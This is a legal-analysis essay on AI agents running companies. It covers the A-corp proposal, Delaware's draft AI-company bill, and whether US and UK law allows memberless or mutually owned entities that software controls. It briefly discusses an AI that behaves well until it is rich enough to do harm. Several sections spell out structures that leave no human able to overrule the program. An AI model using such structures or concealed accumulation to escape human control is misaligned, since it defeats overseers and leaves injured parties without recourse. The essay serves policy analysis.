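LoPucki's answer to the danger is to ban companies that software controls. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from a similar worry but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the law should eventually require AI agents to act through companies owned by identifiable humans, which they call algorithmic corporations, or A-corps. LoPucki objects to entities that no human may overrule, and an A-corp has an owner, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Delaware's draft bill on the artificial intelligence company (AIC) would create something similar on a trial basis, with weaker rules about who the owner is.

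### Which AI did it?

Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody knows who was running the copy that approved the connection.

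A prosecutor would first look for a human behind that copy. "Thin" identity is the link between an AI system's act and a responsible person. Banks establish something similar when they check who their customers are. The link is harder to establish with AI, because starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company. Even people who mean no harm have a reason to hide the link, since anyone who runs an AI agent risks a lawsuit over what it does.

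"Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart, so that a penalty reaches the right one. If a Walmart employee attacks a customer, the law can punish the employee. This is necessary because Walmart often could not have foreseen the attack. Arbel and colleagues expect the same problem with AI agents, whose owners cannot check every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. They think a penalty would work, even if the software felt no fear or loss, as long as it made an agent's goal harder to reach and the agent changed its behaviour as a result.

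It is hard to say what counts as one agent. Seventeen copies of an AI might be one agent or seventeen. Models from different companies may work towards the same goal, and an agent may run for years while its model, instructions and memory all change. The paper's test is whether the goals are shared, which it illustrates with twins. Betty misbehaves, but Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, punishing only one won't work either, and the law has to penalise both.

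### How an A-corp would work

An A-corp would have the ordinary powers of a company. Its human owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with transfers of land.

Suppose Ruth moves her map business into an A-corp. She gives an AI manager a secret digital key, and the law treats anything signed with that key as the company's act. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other programs, letting one look up paper prices but spend nothing and another buy up to $100 of supplies. A public register lists the matching public keys and the limits of each permission, so a paper mill's computer can check in a fraction of a second whether a program ordering $8,000 of paper is authorized to do so. Web browsers already make this kind of check when they connect to a secure site.

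The register would largely solve Kestrel Vending's problem with its $400 lease. If the program's permission stopped at $300 a month, its acceptance of the lease would fail the check, and the hospital would know before it handed over the lobby space. In return, an A-corp could never disown an act that passed the check. An ordinary employer can sometimes show that an employee was acting outside her job, but an A-corp would have no such defence, because the law would not recognise the program as a person separate from the company.

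Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability, at least at first. They reason that making an owner pay for harm she could not have prevented has no deterrent effect, and that limited liability would attract people to the new form. Courts could still hold an owner liable if she underfunds the company, mixes its money with her own or orders the wrongdoing. The deterrence argument is sound, but an injured person also wants compensation, and the proposal does not require an A-corp to hold a minimum amount.

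### Whether a company would behave like one agent

Thin identity follows fairly directly from disclosed ownership. The argument for thick identity is more speculative, because Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge without anyone deciding how many agents a company contains.

The argument starts from the fact that an AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. If it can hold these only through an A-corp, a fine or an award of damages leaves it less able to pursue that goal. The AI manager therefore has a reason to give wide permissions only to programs that share its goals. In one example, an AI told to book a flight to Istanbul controls the company, and another told to book a flight to Copenhagen asks to help. The Istanbul program might let the other research cars to the airport, but it would keep control of the budget. Companies whose managers give wide permissions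 to the wrong programs will waste their money and fail, so most of the survivors should act as if they had a single set of goals and respond to penalties accordingly.

An online simulation accompanying the paper lets visitors change the legal penalties and watch how language models respond. The simulation is evidence that a model can react to a penalty it has been told about, but much weaker evidence that competition would sort whole companies in the way the paper describes.

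The theory also fits poorly with human ownership, because an A-corp's owner may take the profits or close the company regardless of the software's goals. Arbel and colleagues concede this in a footnote and suggest that the owner of a successful company might let the AI spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Without this salary, the software has less to lose, and a fine falls mainly on the owner.

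The sister companies in Hoel and Aguirre's Marshall Islands scenario are a harder case. Like the twins who are happy if either succeeds, they share a goal that survives if one company is closed. Arbel and colleagues think registration and capital costs would discourage AI systems from forming companies in large numbers, but modest costs would hardly deter a group that forms companies to keep its assets away from a regulator. Disclosing ownership is a better answer, because a register that shows one person behind five thousand companies gives a court a reason to treat them as one.

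### Why the authors would make it compulsory

Many businesses would prefer to deal with an AI agent backed by a registered company and some money, so some operators would register by choice. But this preference does not protect people who never chose to deal with the operator, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless vehicle. Checks by the other party can also fail or never happen, because a fraudster can give software false credentials, a buyer of illegal goods would rather nobody checked, and an honest merchant may find it cheaper not to ask.

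Arbel and colleagues would therefore require AI agents to use an A-corp for economically significant acts and require businesses to check the agents' credentials, with penalties for either party that fails to comply. A lighter version could cover only fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. They compare the check to a card payment, in which the shop learns that the card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is. That comparison doesn't fit well with their demand that ownership be publicly recorded, and a legislature would have to choose between the two.

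LoPucki would reply that companies can move to whichever country has the loosest requirements. The authors answer that a large economy can enforce the duty at points that are hard to avoid, such as access to American markets and to computing power. They also consider an AI that behaves well until it owns enough to do serious harm. They argue that an A-corp would help such an AI get rich, but that the authorities could see and confiscate its wealth, and that other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would have reasons to oppose it. Confiscation would work only if the authorities noticed the danger in time, and the claim about other A-corps is a guess about how they would behave.

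John Nay, who expects any ban to fail, also argues that a recognised legal form would make AI agents' conduct traceable. That is true of operators who use the form, but Delaware's draft would not require anyone to use an AIC, and an optional form appeals most to people with little to hide.

### The Delaware draft

The proposal takes the form of a 36-page draft dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). On 19 November, Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported that nobody had yet introduced it in the legislature. It would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house, because Delaware's constitution demands that majority for a new tax or licence fee. (Argentina has a bill of its own on AI-run companies.)

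The AIC's single member would designate an AI agent as the company's manager. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions in pursuit of "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. It makes this manager the company's legal agent, so for this one kind of company the software would no longer be legally just a tool. The software could order paper from the mill just as Tomas could, without Bayern's workaround through the operating agreement.

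Only the member may sue in the company's name to enforce its rights, so an AI manager could not flood the courts with challenges, as in the Marshall Islands scenario, unless the member cooperated.

Several provisions serve Nay's aim of traceability. The manager and the member must each document every action they take in a signed record. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation. Its public certificate must name the member, describe the business and state that an AI agent runs it, whereas an ordinary Delaware LLC does not have to name its owner.

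Hoel's objection about inherited rights depends on whether the owner can overrule the AI. The draft has no clause on dismissing a manager, but the member may change the software's "structure, abilities, and training" and may dissolve the company. If the company has no AI manager, the member must run the business and designate a new one within 30 days. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask a court to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital, breaks the law or strays from its stated purpose.

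However, the draft's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change omits the member's power to dissolve the company, so Ruth's agreement might be able to take that power away from her. This would matter less during the trial period, because every applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to shut down its AI agent.

### What the owner would have to pay

In exchange for limited liability, the Delaware General Assembly draft requires the member to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company must meet five conditions:

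- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for the businesses it is in.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum amount.
- It holds at least that minimum amount in cash or something close to cash.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If the minimum were $50,000, an AIC that owed $120,000 would need more than $170,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash.

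If the AIC met these conditions when it acted, a claimant could not make the member pay on the ground that the company was merely her instrument or agent. She would still be liable if she used it for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if she let it do business that she knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" broadly enough to cover conduct that a person should have known was of a prohibited kind, which in ordinary speech is closer to carelessness.

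The duty to add money may matter more than any of these exceptions. Whenever the company's assets fall short of the required level, the member must make up the difference, and a creditor may enforce that duty on the company's behalf. Suppose the AIC above has $200,000 and then loses a lawsuit for $1 million. Its liabilities are now $1.12 million, so it needs more than $1.17 million in assets. Read literally, the draft makes the member owe the company more than $970,000.

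That would leave little of the limited liability that the draft grants elsewhere, and a court would have to reconcile the two provisions. If it chose the literal reading, victims would be far better protected than they are against an ordinary LLC, but they could collect only what the member can pay. An applicant must show when it applies that it is adequately capitalised, but the draft doesn't clearly require it to stay that way. If the member is an LLC whose only asset is the AIC, it has nothing else with which to pay a creditor's valid claim.

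### What an AI manager is presumed to know

Section 81-103 of the Delaware General Assembly draft uses presumptions to deal with Hoel and Aguirre's worry about proving what a company run by software intended. It presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen.

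These presumptions are severe. Fenwick's AI manager might sell an outdoor shop maps showing a footbridge that a flood has washed away. If a news report about the flood was in the model's training data, the company is presumed to have known that the bridge was gone, even if the program never used the report. If a walker's injury was foreseeable, the program is presumed to have intended it. A human publisher who made the same mistake would normally be accused of carelessness.

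A claimant would no longer have to search the software's logs for evidence of a guilty state of mind. The company would instead have to produce evidence to the contrary, and the draft doesn't specify what would be enough. A model trained on a large part of the internet could probably "derive" most published facts.

The presumptions apply to the software and the company, not the member. They make it easier to win against an AIC, but they don't show that the member knew anything, and she keeps her protection unless a claimant proves one of the exceptions against her. The rule on intention mentions only the AI agent, so a court would also have to use agency law to attribute the intention to the company.

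### A trial of thirty months

The first AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which firms test something new under supervision and with exemptions from some rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last at most 24 months. The act would expire 36 months after it became law unless the legislature extended it.

A committee with ten voting members would approve applicants. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would each sit on it or send someone else. The committee could exempt an applicant from particular state laws if the responsible agency agreed, but not from criminal law, consumer protection law or claims for damages. The Secretary, as administrator, could suspend a test and order the AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds, such as a crime or harm to Delaware residents.

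The Delaware General Assembly draft allows a participant to test its AI agent only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. So Fenwick's maps could go to shops but not to hikers. Quinn introduces the subject with Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. On these definitions, a shop like that could not serve walk-in customers as part of the test. The restriction may be a drafting mistake, since the draft also provides for consumer protection complaints.

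When the trial ends, participants must stop offering the service and carry out or hand over any continuing duties. But the draft does not expressly dissolve the AIC at that point, or specify what happens to one that still exists when the act expires.

### Secrecy and the objections to it

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about the AIC, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, announced an investigation into the plan's "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency".

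The text clearly supports the complaint about transparency. Records that applicants and participants submit to the Secretary or the committee would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. No one could appeal the committee's decisions to approve, refuse or revoke.

In the draft's defence, the state could share the records with other Delaware agencies, federal and foreign regulators, and grand juries, so they would be kept secret mainly from the public. The committee would also have to publish a final report on the programme. It makes sense to protect trade secrets, because firms may well refuse to describe their models to an official who might have to release the description, but the exemption goes much further. Complaints and investigation findings stay out of the public record even after officials pass them to another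 agency, although they would help people decide whether to trust an AIC.

The proposal's origins make openness more important. Nay, the head of Norm Ai, and the Secretary of State together made the public case for the AIC. Under the draft, the Secretary would chair the committee, choose two of its members, run the sandbox day to day and set the minimum capital. The draft would not stop Norm Ai from applying through a Delaware company, and it has no conflict-of-interest rule for the committee, so any such rule would have to come from other Delaware law. The state also has an interest in attracting registrations, and each AIC would pay it $1,000 a year in tax.

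### Whether there is a human at the end of the chain

The A-corp proposal requires identifiable human owners, whereas the Delaware General Assembly draft requires only a member. Under the draft's chapter on AICs, that member may be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. Under its sandbox chapter, however, only an entity may apply, which excludes individuals, and the applicant must become the member. It therefore seems that no human could own an AIC directly during the trial.

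Ruth would therefore have to use a company such as Larch Holdings LLC, and the AIC's certificate would name Larch, not Ruth. On the application form, the applicant would name a contact person and disclose any convictions or regulatory trouble involving its "key personnel". The draft does not require the form to include a question about who owns the applicant, though the committee could add one and refuse any applicant that would not answer.

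The draft ensures there is a human to contact. The AIC must give its registered agent the name of a member representative, who must be an individual. The agent must have a staffed office in Delaware and serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, which should keep out firms set up only to serve AICs. The representative submits to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts by accepting the role. But she need not own any part of the AIC or its member, and the draft does not make her responsible for what the AIC does.

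Bayern's construction would fail if applied to the AIC, because an AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member. An ordinary Delaware LLC has 90 days to find a new member, but an AIC does not, and no operating agreement can change this. The same steps might still work on Larch, the AIC's only member. Ruth could direct Larch, in its operating agreement, to act as a program determines, and then withdraw from Larch. If Larch dissolved, the AIC would lose its only member and dissolve too. If Larch survived, the AIC would still have its member, and no human would own either company.

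His fallback of two companies that own each other might survive as well. The draft bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, but it does not expressly bar one from owning an ordinary LLC. Ruth could transfer her membership in Larch to the AIC, so that Larch and the AIC owned each other. Larch would then have a duty to keep the AIC funded but no source of money other than the AIC. The Secretary could shut the arrangement down as contrary to public policy, but only after finding out about it, and the draft does not expressly require Larch to report a change in its ownership.

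A short amendment could deal with both routes by requiring a named human at the top of the chain and prompt notice of any change. Without that amendment, whether an AIC must have a human owner depends partly on ordinary LLC law, particularly on whether Larch can continue to exist after Ruth leaves.

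## Whether an American LLC can outlive its last member

Whether Larch survives Ruth's departure depends on the LLC statute of the state where she formed it. Most states treat the loss of the last member as a reason to dissolve the company, but they differ on how far an operating agreement can change that rule. Bayern's reading is much stronger under the uniform act than under Delaware law.

### What the statutes require

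Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves on "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". On Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern calls this "just a default rule" that an operating agreement can change or eliminate. He points out that the act's list of rules that an agreement may not alter includes some grounds for dissolution but not this one. The drafters' comment also supports this reading, since it describes the whole dissolution section as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators. An agreement could therefore provide that Kestrel Vending continues indefinitely without members, and the wording of the act gives a court little reason to refuse to enforce that provision.

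Delaware's rule is stricter. Under the Delaware Code's *Dissolution* provisions, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", with two exceptions. One applies if the last member's personal representative, such as an executor, agrees within 90 days to continue the company and to become a member or name someone who will. The other applies if a new member joins within 90 days under a clause in the LLC agreement written for that situation. The agreement can set a different period. Under both exceptions somebody has to become a member, and the new membership is backdated to the moment the last one ended, so the law treats the company as never having been without a member.

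Other parts of the statute support the strict reading. The clause that lets members dissolve a company by vote begins with "unless otherwise provided" in the agreement, but the clause on memberless companies does not. A defender of Bayern might cite a separate subsection, which provides that a member's resignation does not normally dissolve the company, but applying it to the last member would leave the clause on memberless companies with almost no effect. The Delaware Code also defines an LLC as "having 1 or more members".

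New York allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* repeats Bayern's suggestion that the agreement could set a period of a million years. But the wording Bayern quotes differs from Delaware's only in the number of days, and in Delaware it sets a deadline for admitting a new member. If a New York court read it the same way, a company that never intended to admit anyone would have trouble relying on it.

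A careful founder might therefore give the program the power to admit a new member at any time in the next thousand years. On day 91, nobody could prove that the program would never use it. But a court could decide that a clause nobody expects the program to use is not a genuine provision for a new member.

Bayern finds more support for memberless LLCs in other states' laws. As of 2019, Virginia let people form an LLC with no members and set no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave. Minnesota's 90-day period starts only after a first member has joined, so it does not apply to an LLC that has never had one. North Carolina had dropped a requirement that a new LLC have at least one member.

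Provisions allowing an LLC to have no members usually exist for shelf companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one. They show that legislatures have considered LLCs without members, but they are weaker evidence that any legislature meant such an LLC to do business for years. Bayern accepts that a shelf company differs from an entity run by software, but argues that Scherer's objections would rule out both.

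### Scherer's objections

Bayern replies that Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) relies heavily on definitions. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and Scherer concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless".

Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that New York has a separate section on companies that lose their last member. If the definition were decisive, a company would cease to exist when its only member died, and the 180-day grace period would be pointless. He adds that the Uniform Law Commission has told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions. His arguments convincingly rebut the claim that an LLC can never be without members. They give less support to the claim that it can remain without them permanently, since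 a definition can still describe the normal case, with a grace period as an exception.

Scherer also argues that the uniform act requires either members or managers to run an LLC. Bayern replies that the act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed, so one with neither members nor managers technically counts as member-managed. He is right about the wording, although it's hard to believe the drafters had such a company in mind.

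Scherer's weakest argument is that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which he takes as a sign that the legislature expected humans to be in control. But companies have managed other companies for decades, and Bayern cites a Florida statute that uses the phrase "his or her debts" for creditors, many of which are banks.

Judges would probably give the most weight to the objection that the result is absurd. Courts sometimes reject a literal reading of a statute when no legislature could have wanted its consequences, and Scherer thinks they would do so here. Bayern agrees that consequences matter, but asks what harm a court would be preventing. He points out that lawyers once considered single-owner companies a dubious use of statutes written for several owners, and that such companies are now common.

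The comparison is limited because a single owner can change the company's course or close it. LLC law gives members broad freedom of contract so that they can arrange their own affairs, and the Delaware Code defines an operating agreement as an agreement "of the member or members". Once Marta is gone, Kestrel has no member whose affairs the agreement can arrange. Bayern could reply that she made the agreement while she was a member, and that the law often enforces people's instructions after they have left or died. But it usually does so with limits, and a court might want some limits before letting a company run on Marta's instructions forever.

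LoPucki also doubts the memberless reading, but the only support he cites is two of Scherer's blog posts, so his doubts are not independent of Scherer's.

### What happens on day 91

Suppose Marta withdraws from Kestrel on 1 March and nobody replaces her. Under the uniform act, Kestrel dissolves when the 90-day limit ends on 30 May, unless its agreement removes that limit. If the agreement does remove it, then on Bayern's reading the program can go on signing leases after that date.

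In Delaware, the consequences could begin earlier, because a company there dissolves whenever it has no members, unless an exception applies. If nobody has joined by 30 May, a court could hold that Kestrel dissolved on 1 March and should not have signed new leases in the spring.

Even then, Kestrel would still exist. Scherer quotes a 1934 New York decision that called dissolution the "utter extinction" of a corporation, but Bayern notes that the state's highest court reversed that decision the next year. Winding up the company could take years. Bayern adds that nonmembers can do it, and that an algorithm could control the company meanwhile.

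Winding up a company is a much smaller power than running one. Under the Delaware Code, those who wind up a company may bring and defend lawsuits, but they must provide for claims likely to emerge in the following ten years. The program could defend Kestrel against the hospital's claim over its ruined floor, but it would have to sell the vending machines rather than find another lobby for them.

It is less clear who would make it do so. Delaware assigns the winding up to a manager or, if there is none, to the members or someone they approve. The Court of Chancery, the state's business court, can take over if a member, a manager, or a member's personal representative or assignee asks. Kestrel has no member or manager. The filing office would not notice that day 91 had passed, because it keeps no list of members.

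Bayern emphasizes that an operating agreement is private, so an opponent would first have to discover that the company had no members and then prove it. He adds that the people behind the company could rewrite the agreement before a court saw it, or invent a member. That may be true, but it is an argument about the odds of being caught. Such deception would also give up an advantage LoPucki saw in companies, that software can use one as an identity without committing fraud.

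Delaware also lets an LLC's agreement set out how the company may revoke its own dissolution, so Kestrel's might let the program do it with a signed message. But unless someone had joined in the meantime, Kestrel would still have no members, and the same clause would dissolve it again.

### Two companies that own each other

A founder can avoid most of these arguments by making sure the company always has a member. In the version Bayern and LoPucki both accept, Marta forms a second company, Plover LLC, and gives it a similar operating agreement. On 28 February, Kestrel admits Plover as a member and Plover admits Kestrel. On 1 March, Marta withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, so the 90 days never start.

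The order of the steps matters. If Marta left before the companies had admitted each other, neither would have any members, and she would again have to argue about default rules.

LoPucki notes that both the uniform act and Delaware law let an entity be a member, and he concludes that a pair like this is probably possible in all or nearly all American jurisdictions. Even Scherer may not disagree. Bayern reads him as accepting that the practical substitutes would work, and quotes a 2017 post in which Scherer saw no provisions "that would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

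The pair is vulnerable because each company depends on the other. Under the Delaware Code's *Events of bankruptcy* (2023), a company that files for bankruptcy stops being a member of any LLC it belongs to, unless the LLC's agreement says otherwise or all the members consent. If Plover filed on 30 April and Kestrel's agreement did not address bankruptcy, Kestrel would lose its only member that day and have until 29 July to find another. One sentence in Kestrel's agreement, stating that a member remains a member after filing for bankruptcy, would prevent this.

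Dissolution is harder to address through drafting. If Plover dissolved, Kestrel would not automatically dissolve too. But under the Delaware Code's *Powers of estate of deceased or incompetent member*, the personal representative of a dissolved entity may exercise that entity's powers as a member. If a court appointed a trustee to wind up Plover, and the trustee qualified as its personal representative, a human would hold the powers of Kestrel's only member and might be able to replace the program. Marta could guard against that by giving Plover no vote in Kestrel. The trustee might still be able to sell Plover's stake, but the buyer would not get a vote either.

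### A member with no money and no vote

Marta could also leave behind a human member who has no power. She pays her neighbour Iris $500 to join Kestrel on 28 February, under an agreement that gives Iris no vote and no share of the profits. Marta leaves the next day. Kestrel still has a member on 31 May, so no court needs to decide whether an LLC can exist without one.

This kind of member has no unusual features. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Limited-Liability Companies* (2025) defines "noneconomic member," and Delaware law allows an LLC agreement to deny a member any vote.

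Marta also has to stop Iris from rewriting the agreement, which a sole member can normally do. Bayern notes that the uniform act lets an agreement require an outsider's approval for any amendment, or make amendments depend on a condition. Marta could make the condition a message of approval signed with the program's key. Iris could not then take control away from the program without that message.

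In a state that follows the uniform act, Iris would keep at least the right to ask a court to dissolve the company as unworkable, because the operating agreement cannot remove that right. Bayern suggests having members promise in a separate contract not to seek dissolution. He also cites a 2010 decision in which a New York appeals court called dissolution "a drastic remedy" and asked whether the company could still achieve its purpose under its operating agreement. If Kestrel's stated purpose is to run vending machines as the program directs, Iris would probably lose while the machines were running.

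A human member can also die. In Delaware, Iris's executor would have 90 days to agree to continue Kestrel and to become its member or name someone else, but an executor has little reason to bother when the membership is worth nothing. Marta could name a line of successors in the agreement, each becoming a member when the previous one died. The arrangement could then last for decades, but it would end once no willing successor was left.

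This version gives the police someone to question, but it gives nobody the power to overrule the program.

### A company as the only member

If the member does not have to be human, Marta might try using a single holding company. On 28 February, Kestrel admits Heron Holdings LLC, which she owns, and on 1 March she withdraws from Kestrel. On 31 May, Kestrel is in good standing with one member. But Marta still owns Kestrel indirectly through Heron, which she controls, and she can use Heron to dismiss the program unless Kestrel's agreement restricts Heron's power to do so.

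To remove herself entirely, she would also have to leave Heron. If she left on 1 March, Heron would then have no members, and under the uniform act's default rule it would dissolve once 30 May had passed. Kestrel would still have a member on 31 May, because Heron would continue to exist while someone wound it up. But winding up Heron would mean disposing of its assets, including its membership in Kestrel, and whoever acquired that membership might well be a human or a company that humans own.

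A third company above Heron would only delay the same result. The chain of owners has to end with a human, form a loop, as Kestrel and Plover do, or reach an entity that the law allows to exist without owners, such as a foundation or a purpose trust.

### What would settle the question

Bayern cites no court decision on whether an LLC run by software can continue without members. His dispute with Scherer is about statutory wording, drafters' comments and comparisons with other kinds of business, and no judge seems to have had to settle it yet.

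Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, has said that "human touches" in the state's law probably prevent an AI from forming a company. In Bayern's construction, however, a human forms the company, and the dispute is about what happens after that person leaves. Patibanda-Sanchez's remark is more of a problem for LoPucki's prediction that software will form new companies to copy itself. LoPucki cites Bayern's view that legal personhood is "like fire", since anyone who has it can pass it on, so a company run by software could form others. If Patibanda-Sanchez is right, the software would at least have to hire a human to help.

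The clearest test would be a case under the uniform act about a company whose agreement removes the 90-day limit. A landlord might argue, for instance, that its tenant had dissolved before signing the lease. A decision by a state's highest court would settle the law of that state. Scherer would have to be right in every state, because founders could form their companies in any one state that accepted Bayern's view and rely on the internal affairs doctrine elsewhere.

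Legislatures could act faster, and Powell notes that LLC statutes are easy to amend. A state that follows the uniform act could add the 90-day rule to the rules that an agreement may not change. Delaware could delete the words that allow "such other period", or extend the stricter rule in its AIC draft to every LLC.

Those amendments would end the memberless LLC but would not stop the workarounds. To stop Kestrel and Plover, a statute would have to require a human at the top of every chain of ownership. To stop the arrangement with Iris, it would also have to give that human the power to overrule the software, regardless of any agreement to the contrary.

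Bans on legal personhood for AI would probably not cover any of these arrangements. Bayern's construction does not require the program to be a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four states that have enacted such bans: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further and would bar AI from holding corporate office, but Kestrel's program holds no office.

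A founder could also avoid LLC law. LoPucki describes two Delaware corporations that manage each other in place of boards of directors. The subsidiary issues all its shares to the parent, and the parent issues none, which he argues Delaware law permits. A few courts have treated a corporation's founders as its owners when it had issued no shares, so in his design the founder is also a company. The founding company renounces any claim to the parent and then dissolves, which leaves nobody to claim the shares.

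## Whether British, German and Swiss company law allow it

The last step of that design would fail in Britain. A British company must have a member from the start, so the founding company would have to hold at least one share in the parent. When a company dissolves, everything it owns passes to the Crown. The British government's guide *Claiming money or property from a dissolved company* lists shares among those assets, so the Crown would become the parent's owner.

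In their 2017 comparison, Bayern and colleagues tested the wider argument abroad by looking for a legal entity that software could occupy in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. They took no position on whether anyone should create one. They found nothing as flexible as the American LLC, partly because ordinary companies in all three countries need a human director. Marta, who only had to remove the owner of Kestrel Vending in America, would also have to deal with its manager in Europe.

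### A British company needs one human director

The *Companies Act 2006, Part 10* (2006) requires every British company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Companies can also be directors, but according to the official note to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), one company cannot be the sole director of another.

Suppose Marta sets up Kestrel Vending Ltd in London and appoints Priya as its only director. The company uses the standard internal rules in the *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, which let directors delegate any of their powers to a "person or committee" and take them back at any time. An AI program is neither, so Priya can't delegate her powers to it. She can use it as a tool and approve every lease it proposes, but she remains free to reject any of them. Bayern and colleagues conclude that the need for a human director prevents software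 from controlling a British company on its own.

LoPucki suggests appointing two companies as extra directors to outvote the human director. If Marta appointed Kestrel and Plover, her two American LLCs that own each other, the program could win every board vote by two to one. Priya would still have a director's legal duties and could resign or alert the authorities, but she could not block a lease.

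Bayern and colleagues expected Parliament to close this route. It had passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, but by August 2026 the ban was in force only "for specified purposes". Once it applies fully, new appointments of companies as directors will be void and existing ones will end a year later, unless regulations make an exception. Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform* describes the planned exception, which would cover a company only if all its own directors are human and have verified their identities. Kestrel and Plover would not qualify. The timing of these changes is still unclear.

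If Priya resigned and nobody replaced her, Part 10 would not dissolve the company. The Secretary of State could order it to appoint a human within one to three months. If the company disobeyed, it and its officers would commit an offence punishable by a fine, with a further fine for each day of delay. The program would also have trouble doing business in the meantime. The acts of "a person acting as a director" are valid even if the appointment was defective, but a program is not a person, so a landlord could not use that rule to defend a lease the program signed alone.

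### When a British company has no member left

The ownership rules are also stricter than in America. LoPucki points out that a transfer of a British company's shares to its own subsidiary is void, so Kestrel Ltd and Plover Ltd could not own each other. A company may not buy back its own shares if only redeemable shares or shares it holds itself would remain. Under the *Companies Act 2006, Part 18* (2006), an acquisition that breaks the rules is void, and the officers responsible can go to prison for up to two years.

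Part 18 has a possible gap, which Bayern and colleagues do not discuss. A limited company may acquire "any of its own fully paid shares" if it gives nothing of value in return. Read literally, this would let Marta give Kestrel its only share. A court would have to decide whether a company can be its own sole member, and it might well hold that the rule applies only when there are other shareholders. Even if the gift were valid, it would do little to give the software control, because Priya would still be the director and no shareholder could dismiss her.

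If a company has no shareholders or directors left because they have died, the Model Articles allow the personal representatives of the last shareholder to die to appoint a new director, which puts a human back in charge.

Marta would do better to give the British company a foreign owner. One of LoPucki's strategies is for an ownerless entity from one country to own a company in another. If Kestrel LLC held all the shares in Kestrel Ltd, the program could use the LLC's votes to replace a director who ignored its instructions. The British company would have an owner, as the law requires, and American law would determine whether the LLC could exist without human members.

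### The limited liability partnership

A British limited liability partnership (LLP) needs no directors, so it avoids the main obstacle. Under the *Limited Liability Partnerships Act 2000*, an LLP is a legal person separate from its members, which can be companies. The members' rights and duties depend mostly on a private agreement, which they need not file or even write down. But at least two persons must form the LLP, and they must intend to carry on a business for profit, which would exclude a non-profit archive like the one Bayern and colleagues imagine.

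The authors describe two routes. In the first, two companies form an LLP and agree that it will act as the program determines. Courts interpret LLP agreements much as they do other contracts, and the authors see no reason in principle why this one should fail. The members would still have to approve the accounts and returns.

The drawback is that whoever controls the two companies can change the agreement. Marta could avoid this by making Kestrel LLC and Plover LLC the two members, since they own each other and both follow the program. This seems the most promising British route, because the only unusual thing British law would have to allow is an agreement to follow software.

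Identity checks may be an obstacle. Since 18 November 2025, the document that forms an LLP has had to confirm that each individual member has a verified identity. Ashfords' *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2025) lists LLP members among the people who must now verify their identity. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a member that is itself a company will have to name directors or managing officers with verified identities, and the registrar will reject a registration that names none. DLA Piper's *Identity verification and other company law aspects of the economic crime* (2025) dates some of the LLP checks to late 2026 or 2027. Kestrel LLC would then need a human officer to name.

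In the second route, both members leave at the same time. The LLP Act makes a sole remaining member liable for new debts if she knows that the LLP has carried on business with only one member for more than six months. If both have left, there is no one to hold liable. No rule dissolves the LLP automatically, so in theory the program could keep making contracts.

Bayern and colleagues think this version is unlikely to be stable. The Act also lets a new member join only by agreement with the existing members, so an LLP that has none seems unable to admit anyone. Former members can still bind the LLP to contracts with outsiders until those outsiders learn that they have left or the registrar receives notice. Reporting all the departures to the registrar would reveal that the LLP has no members.

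A creditor could also ask a court to wind up the LLP, even if it was solvent. The Insolvency Service's *LLPs* (2013), a manual for the officials who handle these cases, lists a fall below two members as a ground for winding up. But a supplier has little reason to go to court if the program pays it on time. The filing duties are harder to avoid, because an LLP without members has nobody to approve its accounts, and the registrar can eventually strike it off for failing to file.

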